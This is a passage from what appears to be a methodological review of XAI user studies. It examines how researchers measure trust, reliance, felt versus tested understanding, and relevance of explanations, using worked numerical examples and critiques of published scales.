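If the definition of trust includes vulnerability, an experiment on trust must give participants something to lose when the AI is wrong. Vereschak and colleagues would say that a study without such stakes measures confidence, whatever its questionnaire is called. By that standard, the law students were also reporting confidence, because they were not deciding whether to release a real defendant. The survey found that researchers seldom included all the elements of trust in their procedures and measures.

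The questionnaires varied as much as the definitions. Vereschak and colleagues counted 21 different questionnaires among 32 papers that used one with several items. Nineteen papers had altered their questionnaire, for example by changing words or dropping items, and eight of those did not report the changes. None had validated the altered version. Eleven papers used the checklist by Jian and colleagues, in which five items express distrust and are reverse-scored. Many researchers now regard distrust as a separate attitude, since a person can have strong reasons both to trust a system and to be wary of it.

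*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Finding any overall pattern is interesting, given how differently researchers measure trust. But the additional trust isn't necessarily deserved, as the bail experiment showed.

### Comparing trust with the quality of the AI

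Trust is calibrated when it matches how good the AI is. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 German speakers to imagine running a company and choosing a model to recognise handwritten digits. All participants first compared two models by their accuracy. One had 99% test accuracy and 80% validation accuracy, and the other had 95% and 90%. Newen and colleagues considered the second model better because the first had probably memorised its data. Participants also trusted the second model more, rating it 2.37 and the first 2.95 on a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust.

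A group of 100 participants also saw pictures from Unsupervised DeepView, an XAI method that maps which images a model is uncertain about. They compared two more models with identical accuracy figures and rated the less uncertain one better, at 2.91 against 3.51. Newen and colleagues concluded that the method helps people calibrate their trust. The ratings show that people could pick the better model, but not that their trust matched its quality, since people who trusted both models far too much could have produced the same difference.

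The study then used a German version of a trust-in-automation scale to compare this group with the 96 participants who had seen only numbers. Newen and colleagues had changed the items to refer to "the explanation" instead of the system, so the scale measured trust in the explanation, whereas the earlier ratings had measured trust in the models. This made some items hard to answer. For example, participants had to judge whether "the actions of the explanation" could have negative consequences, although the explanation was a picture or a pair of percentages.

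A technical error also removed one of the six trust items, about whether the explanation provides security. Cronbach's alpha, an index of how consistently people answer related items, was 0.684 for the five distrust items. The paper gives two values for the five remaining trust items, 0.729 and 0.788. Both groups answered the same ten items, so the missing one does not bias the comparison between them, but the scores can't be compared with those from the full scale. Trust did not differ between the groups (p = 0.933). Mistrust was greater for the pictures, but the difference (p = 0.070) did not meet the study's significance threshold of 0.05, although Newen and colleagues describe it as statistically significant.

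*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring calibration by comparing each person's trust with the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. In the study, 418 adults in the UK each looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment showed the photograph, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a saliency map. Participants received one of five introductions. The shortest had no examples, and the most cautionary warned that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's prediction. Participants also received one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the AI was wrong.

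After each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. They also filled in the 30-item Trust in AI Scale before and after the task. The scale's reliability was high, with a McDonald's omega (an index similar to alpha) of 0.92 and 0.93. The reliability of the slider ratings was 0.78 to 0.82.

Despite these reliabilities, the three slider ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants may not have distinguished the three ideas. Without this discriminant validity, a researcher who had used only the trust slider could not have known whether it measured trust or a guess at the AI's accuracy.

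Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and several measures of the AI's performance. On average, the set of cases explained 31% of the variation in this distance for the trust sliders, and the introductions added about 3%. For the 30-item scale, the corresponding figures were 12% and 1.5%. They infer that people noticed how good the AI was on their cases, and that this experience mattered more than what the introduction told them.

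Simple arithmetic could produce much of this result. Suppose every participant gives a rating of 70 whatever they see. Those whose AI was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and those whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration, even if no participant had noticed how accurate their AI was. The ratings themselves are better evidence of what participants noticed. The set of cases explained only 6% of the variation in slider ratings and 0.2% in scale ratings, so participants seem to have noticed a little. Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

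### Recording what people do

Reported trust is only loosely related to how people use an AI. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice. They also used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and checked the underlying evidence less (−0.29). Correlations of this size leave more than 90% of the variation unexplained, so researchers studying reliance have to measure it directly.

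The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switching rate is how often people change to the AI's answer after first deciding without seeing it. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the way people move from their first estimate to the AI's. Someone who first estimates 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway and scores 0.5.

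None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. In a hypothetical study, users make 100 decisions between two options, and the AI recommends the correct option in 80 of them. One group sees only the recommendations, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
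| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Agreement with the AI | 74 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Gap between the two following rates | 30 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Agreement is the number of recommendations that users followed. Accuracy is the number of correct recommendations they followed plus the wrong ones they rejected, so it is 64 + 10 = 74 without explanations and 76 + 2 = 78 with them.

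Researchers can correctly calculate different measures from the same results and reach different conclusions. Measuring agreement shows that explanations made people rely on the AI much more, while measuring accuracy shows a small improvement. Over-reliance, which is how often users followed wrong advice, rose from 50% to 90%. Comparing how often users followed good and bad advice shows that they can now barely tell the two apart. The users with explanations also did slightly worse than the AI would have done alone.

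In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI without meaningfully changing accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the additional reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, even though the explanation raised their confidence.

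### When the user already agreed with the AI

Following a recommendation is weak evidence of reliance if the user would have made the same choice anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2023 that leave out these cases. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, define them as follows:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched.
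- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user did not switch.

An ideal user would score 100% on both measures. To calculate them for the invented example, suppose the users first decide alone and get 72 cases right: 60 of the 80 where the AI is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Suppose also that they never abandon an answer the AI shares. Without explanations, the users had already chosen the AI's answer in 68 of the 74 cases where they end up agreeing with it. They switch to correct advice in only 4 of the 20 cases they first got wrong and the AI got right, and they resist wrong advice in 10 of the 12 cases they first got right and the AI got wrong. With explanations, they switch in 16 of the 20 and resist in 2 of the 12. Relative AI reliance rises from 20% to 80%, while relative self-reliance falls from 83%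 to 17%.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this opposite movement in an experiment, though the effect was much smaller. Explanations that showed similar examples increased relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, and reduced relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, but the opposite directions make it hard to summarize reliance in a single number.

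*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) offers a single number, the rate of switching to correct advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice. In the invented example it falls from 1.2 to 0.96, so the explanations look harmful. But this ratio can be higher for people who mostly ignore the AI. Someone who switches to correct advice 2% of the time and to wrong advice 1% of the time scores 2, while someone who switches to correct advice 90% of the time and to wrong advice 50% of the time scores 1.8.

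Researchers have not agreed on which cases to count when measuring appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Ten used only users' final decisions, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the user. If the user and the AI both start with the wrong answer and the user keeps it, the first approach counts this as over-reliance and the second excludes it. In the invented example without explanations, over-reliance is 10 of 20 by the first approach and 2 of 12 by the second.

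### Appropriate trust as a common criterion

Löfström and colleagues propose appropriate trust as the shared criterion for comparing explanation methods. They define it by behaviour, as how well users follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, so in the terms used here it is appropriate reliance. They argue that satisfaction, curiosity and similar reactions all feed into the user's mental model of the AI, and that a good mental model should lead to better decisions. Researchers could then compare methods by this outcome rather than by users' feelings. They don't dismiss the subjective criteria, and would still measure satisfaction and faithfulness alongside appropriate trust.

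The proposal has an advantage over the trust questionnaires, because a wrong decision is wrong whatever the participant thinks "trust" means. It would also have exposed the problem in the invented example if researchers had reported both following rates. However, Löfström and colleagues also describe appropriate trust as the user's accuracy, which depends on how often the AI is right.

Suppose the AI in the example were right in only 60 of 100 cases and the users behaved as before. Without explanations, they would follow 80% of the 60 correct recommendations and reject half of the 40 wrong ones, which gives 68 correct decisions. With explanations, they would follow 57 correct recommendations and reject 4 wrong ones, which gives 61. The explanations would then lower accuracy by 7 percentage points, whereas they raised it by 4 when the AI was right 80% of the time. Seven of the studies that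 Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, so the researchers could set how often it erred.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) deals with this dependence by using signal detection theory, from psychology. It separates discrimination, the ability to tell correct from wrong advice, from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice. In the invented example, when users see explanations, their discrimination falls from 0.84 to 0.36 and their bias moves from −0.42 to −1.46, where negative values mean a tendency to accept. Accepting more advice improves the results if the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse if the person is more accurate. The users in the example made 4 more correct decisions because they deferred more to an AI that was more accurate than they were, even though they had become worse at judging its advice.

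Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation by comparing people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. They calculate how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by failing to tell when they should follow it. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a user who cannot tell when to follow it does best to follow every recommendation, provided the user would be right less often alone. Whether people should follow an AI more often therefore depends on how well they would decide without it.

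Even when discrimination is measured separately from bias, it still depends on which cases the study uses. Suppose that 10 of the AI's 20 errors are obvious and 10 are subtle, and that users without explanations reject all the obvious ones and accept all the subtle ones. They follow 10 of 20 wrong recommendations, as in the table. If the researcher replaces five obvious errors with subtle ones, the same users will follow 15 of 20, and the gap between how often they follow correct and wrong recommendations will shrink from 30 points to 5. This fall is as large as the one the explanations caused, even though the users and the AI's overall accuracy are the same.

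A change in the AI's training can have a similar effect. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of two versions of an AI, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. People were worse at adjusting their reliance on the second version. Löfström and colleagues found no threshold for an acceptable level of appropriate trust in any of the surveys they reviewed. A general threshold would be hard to defend, because the same users could meet it with one AI or set of cases and miss it with another. The criterion is easier to defend within a single experiment, where researchers can test every explanation method with the same AI on the same cases.

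## Understandability: the feeling of understanding and tested understanding

A user can rely on an AI appropriately without understanding it. A loan officer may notice that the bank's model often errs on self-employed applicants and overrule it in those cases without knowing how it reaches its decisions. Researchers can measure her understanding by asking her to rate it or by testing her, and the two results can differ.

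### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

A common way to ask is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI, so despite its name the scale is meant to measure felt understanding. Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5. The first is that they understand from the explanation how the tool works. The others are that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells them how to use the tool, is useful to their goals, shows how accurate the tool is, and lets them judge when to trust it. (A ninth statement, about irrelevant details, confused many of the people who reviewed the scale, and the researchers dropped it.)

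Only one of the eight statements mentions understanding. A loan applicant who strongly agrees with it and is neutral about the rest scores 26 out of 40. Another applicant who strongly disagrees that she understands the model, but agrees somewhat with everything else, scores 29.

To check the content of the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They summarized the answers as a content validity ratio, which is 1 if every judge supports a statement, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. Lawshe, who invented the method, counted only "essential" as support, but Hoffman and colleagues also counted "useful but not essential". The average ratio was 0.43 for judges with doctorates and 0.60 for computer scientists, which correspond to about 72% and 80% support.

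They gave 0.50 as the critical value and accepted the lower figures because their sample was relatively large. A larger panel justifies a lower threshold, but these averages come from subgroups, and only 15 judges called themselves computer scientists. The count was also lenient. Most of the judges were technical researchers and three were psychologists, so they could say whether the statements looked appropriate, but their answers are not evidence of how ordinary users interpret them.

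The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the scale, which would normally indicate good reliability, but this doesn't fit the average correlation of 0.71 it reports between the statements. By the usual formula, eight statements with that correlation would have an alpha of about 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 would need an average correlation of only about 0.43. The paper also doesn't state whose answers were used to calculate alpha. If they were the judges' ratings of how essential each statement was, the alpha describes opinions about the questionnaire, not users' satisfaction.

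### A test with eight volunteers

Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some mistakes. Eight students and junior researchers at their institute rated the explanations. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference of about 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, with a p-value just under 0.08.

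Some of the printed numbers cannot be right. The paper gives an F value of 0.455, which would mean a p-value of about 0.5, not the one printed. The decimal point is probably in the wrong place, because if four volunteers rated each version, the printed means and standard deviations give an F of 4.55, which fits the printed p-value. The paper also gives a mean of 42.75, but the maximum on the published form is 40. The volunteers may have filled in a form with nine statements, which would have a maximum of 45.

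The test compared two groups of explanations that should differ, which psychologists call known-groups validity. The paper calls it discriminant validity, but testing that in the standard sense would require measures of other constructs. A questionnaire that measured only how well written the explanations were might have passed too. The bad account of cruise control mentions a "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor", and volunteers could have marked it down for the jargon. The bad account of hurricane forecasting is easy to read. It describes a computer that looks up earlier hurricanes from the same location and picks their most frequent path, and a reader who knew no meteorology would have little reason to doubt it. The paper doesn't report separate ratings for the two accounts.

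Nobody asked the volunteers afterwards how cruise control works. The test therefore provides at best weak evidence that people give higher ratings to explanations that experts consider good, and no evidence that people who give high ratings understand more.

The journal version of the report, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), leaves out the judges' ratings and the test with volunteers. It describes the earlier research as small-scale and calls for more work on validity. Its scale drops the statement about when to trust the tool, leaving seven, and changes "I understand how" the tool works to "I know how". The article also warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

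Neither version reports a factor analysis, which groups questions by how their answers vary together and can show whether a scale measures one attitude or several. A factor analysis in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) grouped ratings of seven qualities into three factors, with understandability mainly in a different factor from trust. The 2018 scale adds the two together, so it may mix separate attitudes. However, ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99 in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026). *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) also reports factor analyses, but its scale measures how well people feel they understand a model's inputs.

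Researchers still use the 2018 version. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave it to 20 people who had tried three XAI methods in a no-code program for building models. They calculated an alpha of 0.74 to "ensure validity" of the answers, but alpha is evidence only of reliability. Novices rated the explanations somewhat higher than experts did (p = 0.082). The novices may have understood the explanations better or expected less of them, and the scale cannot distinguish these possibilities.

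### Four ways to test understanding

Tests avoid this problem by asking for answers that a researcher can mark. Most tests of understanding use one of four tasks:

| Task | Example from the loan case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Will the model approve this other applicant? | The reason for the prediction |
| Answer a what-if question | Would the model still deny her if she were ten years older? | How the model treats very different applicants |
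| Spot errors | What kind of case does the model get wrong? | How it reaches its correct decisions |
| Describe the model | Explain in your own words how the model decides. | Knowledge that people can use but not put into words |

Prediction, also called forward simulation, is quick and easy to mark, but a user can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose she believes that the bank's model denies people for being young, when it denies them for having a low balance. She will correctly predict a denial for every young applicant with a low balance. *Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends asking people to justify each prediction and rate their confidence in it, and her justification would expose the mistake.

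The what-if question about age would expose it too. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which having people manipulate the input revealed differences between explanations that a prediction task had not. But what-if questions can favour one form of explanation. If an applicant has just read that $14,000 in her account would have got her the loan, she can answer "What would have changed the decision?" by repeating that sentence, so the question tests her memory of the explanation.

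A description can reveal mistakes that the researcher never thought to ask about. Users may think aloud, draw a diagram or write an account, and the researcher then has to score the result. Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an expert's account into separate claims and counting how many of them appear in the user's. They divide a short explanation of cruise control into six claims, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who mentions three of them would score 50%, even if she added four false claims, unless the researcher marked those separately.

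Different tasks for testing understanding do not always give the same result. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better, and another in which people ran a simulated factory process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They recommend using more than one task.

### Separating knowledge of the model from knowledge of the domain

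Users may predict a model's decisions correctly because they know about loans, rather than because they understand the model. Most adults would guess that a bank will turn down someone with large debts and no savings, and the model usually will. *Measures for explainable AI* raises the related doubt that users who can already predict what the AI will do may not need it.

A control condition removes the ambiguity. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly divide people into three groups and ask everyone to predict a model's decisions on the same ten applicants. The first group has no information about the model, the second has studied 20 of the model's earlier decisions, and the third has studied the same 20 decisions with explanations. Six of the ten decisions are what most people would expect. The other four are unexpected because the model denies applicants whose balance is slightly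 above $15,000.

| Average number correct | Expected decisions (6) | Odd decisions (4) | Total (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the model | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Earlier decisions | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Earlier decisions with explanations | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The explanations raise people's accuracy in predicting the model's decisions by 10 percentage points. People who know nothing about this model are right 60% of the time, those who have seen its earlier decisions 70%, and those who have also seen explanations 80%. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanations, because both have seen the same decisions and random assignment makes their knowledge of loans similar on average. A researcher who tested only the last group would find the 80% accuracy but couldn't tell how much of it was due to the explanations.

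The choice of applicants matters as much as the control group. If all ten decisions were of the expected kind, the three groups would do equally well and the explanations would look useless, but they would seem much more helpful if all ten decisions followed from the oddity. Guessing is also a problem when most decisions are the same. If the model denies 80% of applicants, a person who always answers "denied" will be right in about 80% of cases.

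An experiment on spotting errors shows how a control group can change the conclusion. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) used models that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer in a sentence. For half of the pictures, the models received a greyscale version while participants saw the colour original. The researchers chose only questions that the models answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. Eighty participants saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. Both groups rated several of the AI's abilities from 1 to 5 without knowing that the models had received some pictures in greyscale.

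These are the average ratings of one model, NLX-GPT, on the greyscale pictures:

| Pictures and ability | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated scenes: colours | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| Computer-generated scenes: shapes | 2.08 | 2.95 |
| Photographs: colours | 1.73 | 2.36 |
| Photographs: shapes | 2.23 | 2.70 |

People correctly rated the model's recognition of colours below its recognition of shapes, whether they saw explanations or only the answers. The lower rating for colours therefore doesn't show on its own that the explanations helped people find the fault. The gap between the two ratings was wider with explanations for the generated scenes (1.02, compared with 0.39 without) and narrower for the photographs (0.34, compared with 0.50).

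The explanations also raised the ratings of every ability, including the one the models had lost. Some explanations named colours that the model could not have seen, such as the green of the trees in a greyscale photograph. Sieker and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the AI seem more competent without making its limitations clearer. One reason for caution is that each participant rated a mixture of pictures from different models, some in colour and some in greyscale, so nobody could learn the weaknesses of a single model over time, as a regular user would.

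### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand a device until they have to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain how things work. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in users of XAI.

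Their model was a random forest that estimated the risk that a borrower would default. Participants explored a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests in which the shading of each cell showed its SHAP value, and they could load more requests or try out invented ones. They then wrote an account of how the model worked, took a test of eight questions and saw their results. A moderator supervised 40 participants by video, and another 107 worked alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

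| Average rating after each stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the model's predictions alone | (not included) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an account lowered the ratings of the supervised group, as in the original psychological experiments. The online group spent less time on it, about 7 minutes instead of 11, and their ratings hardly changed until they saw how badly they had done. Their ratings then fell by one point, which may partly be a reaction to a disappointing score.

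On average, supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and online participants 2.66, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. Chromik and colleagues did not test a group without explanations, so part of this small advantage could have come from general knowledge, such as knowing that people with bad credit records are more likely to default.

The test was also harder than the ratings implied. The researchers had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which features matter more than others, while 7 meant understanding the exact effect of each value and how features interact. Six of the eight questions asked for the model's risk estimate to within a band of 20 percentage points, so a person could deserve a 4 or 5 and still get most of them wrong. On average, the answers were only a little more than one band away from the correct one. However,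 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online ones ended with a lower rating than they had given after exploring the explanations, which is better evidence of an illusion of understanding.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) still names this illusion as the key bias that leads people to misread explanations. An experiment in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) may show how it arises. Participants understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest, but misread what those explanations left unstated. They found a diagram of the whole model, which contained more information, hard to understand. The feeling of understanding seems to depend on how easily people can take in what they are shown. The loan applicant likewise read too much into the clear sentence about $14,000.

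Tested understanding can also rise when felt understanding does not. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes a study in which explanations that showed a model's inner workings improved people's test results but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood the model.

### Explanations with no content

If people's feeling of understanding matches their real understanding, they should give low ratings to uninformative explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this with "placebic" explanations, named after the empty information in Langer's research. Participants chose the age, from 62 to 70, at which an imaginary person or couple should start drawing a US Social Security pension. People who start later receive larger monthly payments for fewer years.

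The researchers divided 189 American adults into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten cases and after each one saw the best filing ages according to a public pension calculator. One group received nothing else. Another received placebic explanations, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third received "actionable" explanations, for example that this person will live long and so should file later to get larger payments. All three groups then took a test on ten new cases without explanations and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

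| Average error in years | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In the test, people who had received actionable explanations were about half a year more accurate than those who had received placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people with no explanation was smaller and not significant (p = 0.07), so the apparent benefit depends on the baseline. However, they earned significantly larger bonuses than either group. The bonus shrank by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so it did not distinguish between answers that were off by four years or more.

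The group without explanations is a proper control, because it saw the same cases and the same correct ages. But the test measured how close people came to the calculator's answers, and the AI's explanations described how the calculator reached them. Participants would therefore get the same score whether they learned how the AI decides or how pensions work. For a pension adviser, the difference may not matter. But in a similar test of the bank's model that denies people with slightly more than $15,000, participants would score well if they knew which loans are sensible, even if they had no idea what the model does.

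The headline finding is that people were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, but the ratings are less clear. Shymanski and colleagues measured satisfaction with the AI agent using three statements, two of which were about enjoyment. The two groups did not differ on these three statements, and a separate test confirmed that their averages were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). Three other statements come closer to felt understanding, such as that the explanations had helped the participant understand the cases better. On these, the researchers could establish neither a difference (p = 0.09) nor equality (p = 0.42). People enjoyed the agent just as much when its explanations told them nothing, but the study does not show whether they also felt they had learned as much.

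People who rated the explanations as more helpful also made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.32). However, participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer, before they filled in the questionnaire. Those who had done well may have credited the explanations, just as Chromik's online participants lowered their ratings after seeing poor results. Researchers comparing felt understanding with tested understanding should therefore collect the ratings before they reveal any scores.

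## Relevance: whether the explanation answers what the user needs

A person can understand an explanation perfectly and still have no use for it. Relevance is meant to measure whether an explanation is useful, but researchers use the word to mean how closely an explanation bears on a question, how closely it bears on a goal, or how important an input is to a model. The same explanation can do well in one of these senses and badly in another.

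### Questions, goals and inputs

An explanation is relevant if it answers the user's question. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) argues that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He calls this alternative the foil. Suppose the loan applicant asks why the bank denied her when it approved a colleague of the same age, who also has $4,000 in his account but earns $80,000. The answer is her income. Her SHAP scores correctly explain why she scored below the model's average prediction: her balance contributed most (−0.22) and her income far less (−0.05). But they would mislead her about why the colleague was approved and she was not.

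Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 papers in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* and defined "relevance to the task" as how useful the explanation is for what the user has to do. They separate relevance from fit with the situation, since a complex chart may contain the right information but take too long to read under time pressure.

The applicant might ask, "Which of my details counted most against me?" because she wants the loan next year. The $14,000 counterfactual serves that goal better than the SHAP scores, even though only the scores answer her question. *Metrics for Explainable AI* lists ten questions that users ask and pairs each with a goal, such as "How do I avoid the failure modes?" with wanting to reduce errors. The pairing is a useful start, but people can ask the same question for different reasons. Another applicant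 might ask which details counted most because she suspects discrimination.

The "relevance" of an input is the score that an XAI method gives it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), for example, says that such scores describe "feature relevance for a particular prediction". This kind of relevance describes the model rather than how well the explanation meets the user's needs. If a model assessed a loan application, the score for the applicant's age would be the same whether she wanted to get the loan or complain about age discrimination, but it could help her only with the complaint.

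### Rating items

The easiest way to measure relevance is to ask users about it. The draft of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale had two statements about relevance, one on usefulness to the user's goals and the other on irrelevant details. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the second statement because it confused reviewers. It was the only statement for which agreement lowered the explanation's rating.

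Without it, the scale does not directly penalize padding. If a bank added three paragraphs about the history of credit scoring to its letter, the letter might gain points for sufficient detail and apparent completeness.

The psychologists who reviewed the draft rated the statement about goals highly. Hoffman and colleagues think this is why the psychologists showed less agreement than the computer scientists and electrical engineers, and take it as a sign that psychologists care more about relevance to goals. With only three psychologists, this is weak evidence about the profession. The statement also has little effect on the total score, since a user who strongly disagrees with it but strongly agrees with everything else still scores 36 out of 40.

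Other rating schemes mix relevance with different qualities. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) has a language model play a non-technical user and rate each explanation's "lay user relevancy" from 1 to 5. The model must judge whether the explanation helps the user understand the prediction, presents information understandably and gives insights to act on. The top score is for explanations that are "extremely relevant and helpful for understanding and trusting the prediction". A clear explanation that nobody can act on and a useful one that is hard to read could both get a 3.

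### Seven goals in film recommendation

*Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) studies how seven goals of an explanation depend on one another. The goals come from earlier research on recommender systems: helping users make good decisions (effectiveness), helping them decide faster (efficiency), persuading them, satisfying them, letting them correct the system (scrutability), showing how it works (transparency) and increasing their trust. Not all of these are the user's goals. For example, a cinema may want to persuade someone who only wants to avoid a dull film.

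In the experiment, 240 people described the films they liked and disliked. Crowd workers chose a film for each person from a list of 20 and wrote an explanation aimed at one of the goals. Other workers voted for the best explanation for each person and goal. The original participants then rated the winning explanations and a neutral description of a film from a search engine. Of these participants, 107 gave valid responses.

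Participants rated every explanation on all seven goals from 1 to 4. Each goal had a positive statement, such as "makes me want to watch this movie", and a negative one. Cronbach's alpha for these pairs ranged from 0.67 for scrutability to 0.86 for persuasiveness. These are some of the average ratings from the version of the survey that showed one film at a time:

| Writer's aim | Persuasiveness | Trust | Effectiveness | Transparency |
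|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 2.86 | 2.94 | 2.68 | 2.83 |
| Increase trust | 2.64 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| Help with a good decision | 3.27 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.37 |
| Show the reasoning | 3.13 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 3.20 |
| None (neutral description) | 3.12 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 2.76 |

Explanations written for a single goal did not always do best on the measure for that goal, which suggests that writers can't reliably target one goal at a time. The explanations meant to help people decide got higher ratings for trust than those meant to increase trust, a statistically significant difference. They also got higher ratings for persuasiveness than those meant to persuade, though that difference was not significant. The neutral descriptions were not personalized, yet they did about as well as the best explanations on everything except transparency.

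Despite the paper's subtitle, "The Conflicting Goals of Explanations", the ratings of all seven goals were positively correlated, at least moderately. Ratings of persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency rose and fell together, while those of transparency and scrutability were more distinct. Balog and Radlinski suggest that satisfaction, scrutability and transparency may be enough to cover all seven.

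One possible reason for the correlations is that participants were rating the film rather than the explanation. They gave much higher ratings to explanations of films they liked or wanted to see. But the correlations were about the same for liked and disliked films, so this is unlikely to explain them fully.

The timing of the ratings may matter too. As soon as they had read an explanation, participants judged whether it helped them "determine how well I will like this movie". For someone who hasn't seen the film, that may feel much the same as wanting to watch it, and the difference would become clear only if they watched it and were disappointed. Balog and Radlinski note that other researchers measure effectiveness by comparing people's ratings of an item before and after they try it. In their own study, participants had already seen about half of the films, so the explanations could hardly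 help them decide whether to watch those. Balog and Radlinski advise future researchers to use only unseen films.

A later experiment shows that people can also give high ratings to explanations with invented reasons. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people rate five kinds of explanation for film recommendations. The highest-rated kind, averaging 3.63 out of 5, came from a language model that had received neither the viewer's history nor any information about how the recommender worked. The model made up preferences, so its explanations could not be factual. The lowest-rated kind, averaging 3.12, was about one sentence long and used only the real link that the recommender had found. Longer explanations generally got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46), so length may account for part of the difference.

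### Choices and results

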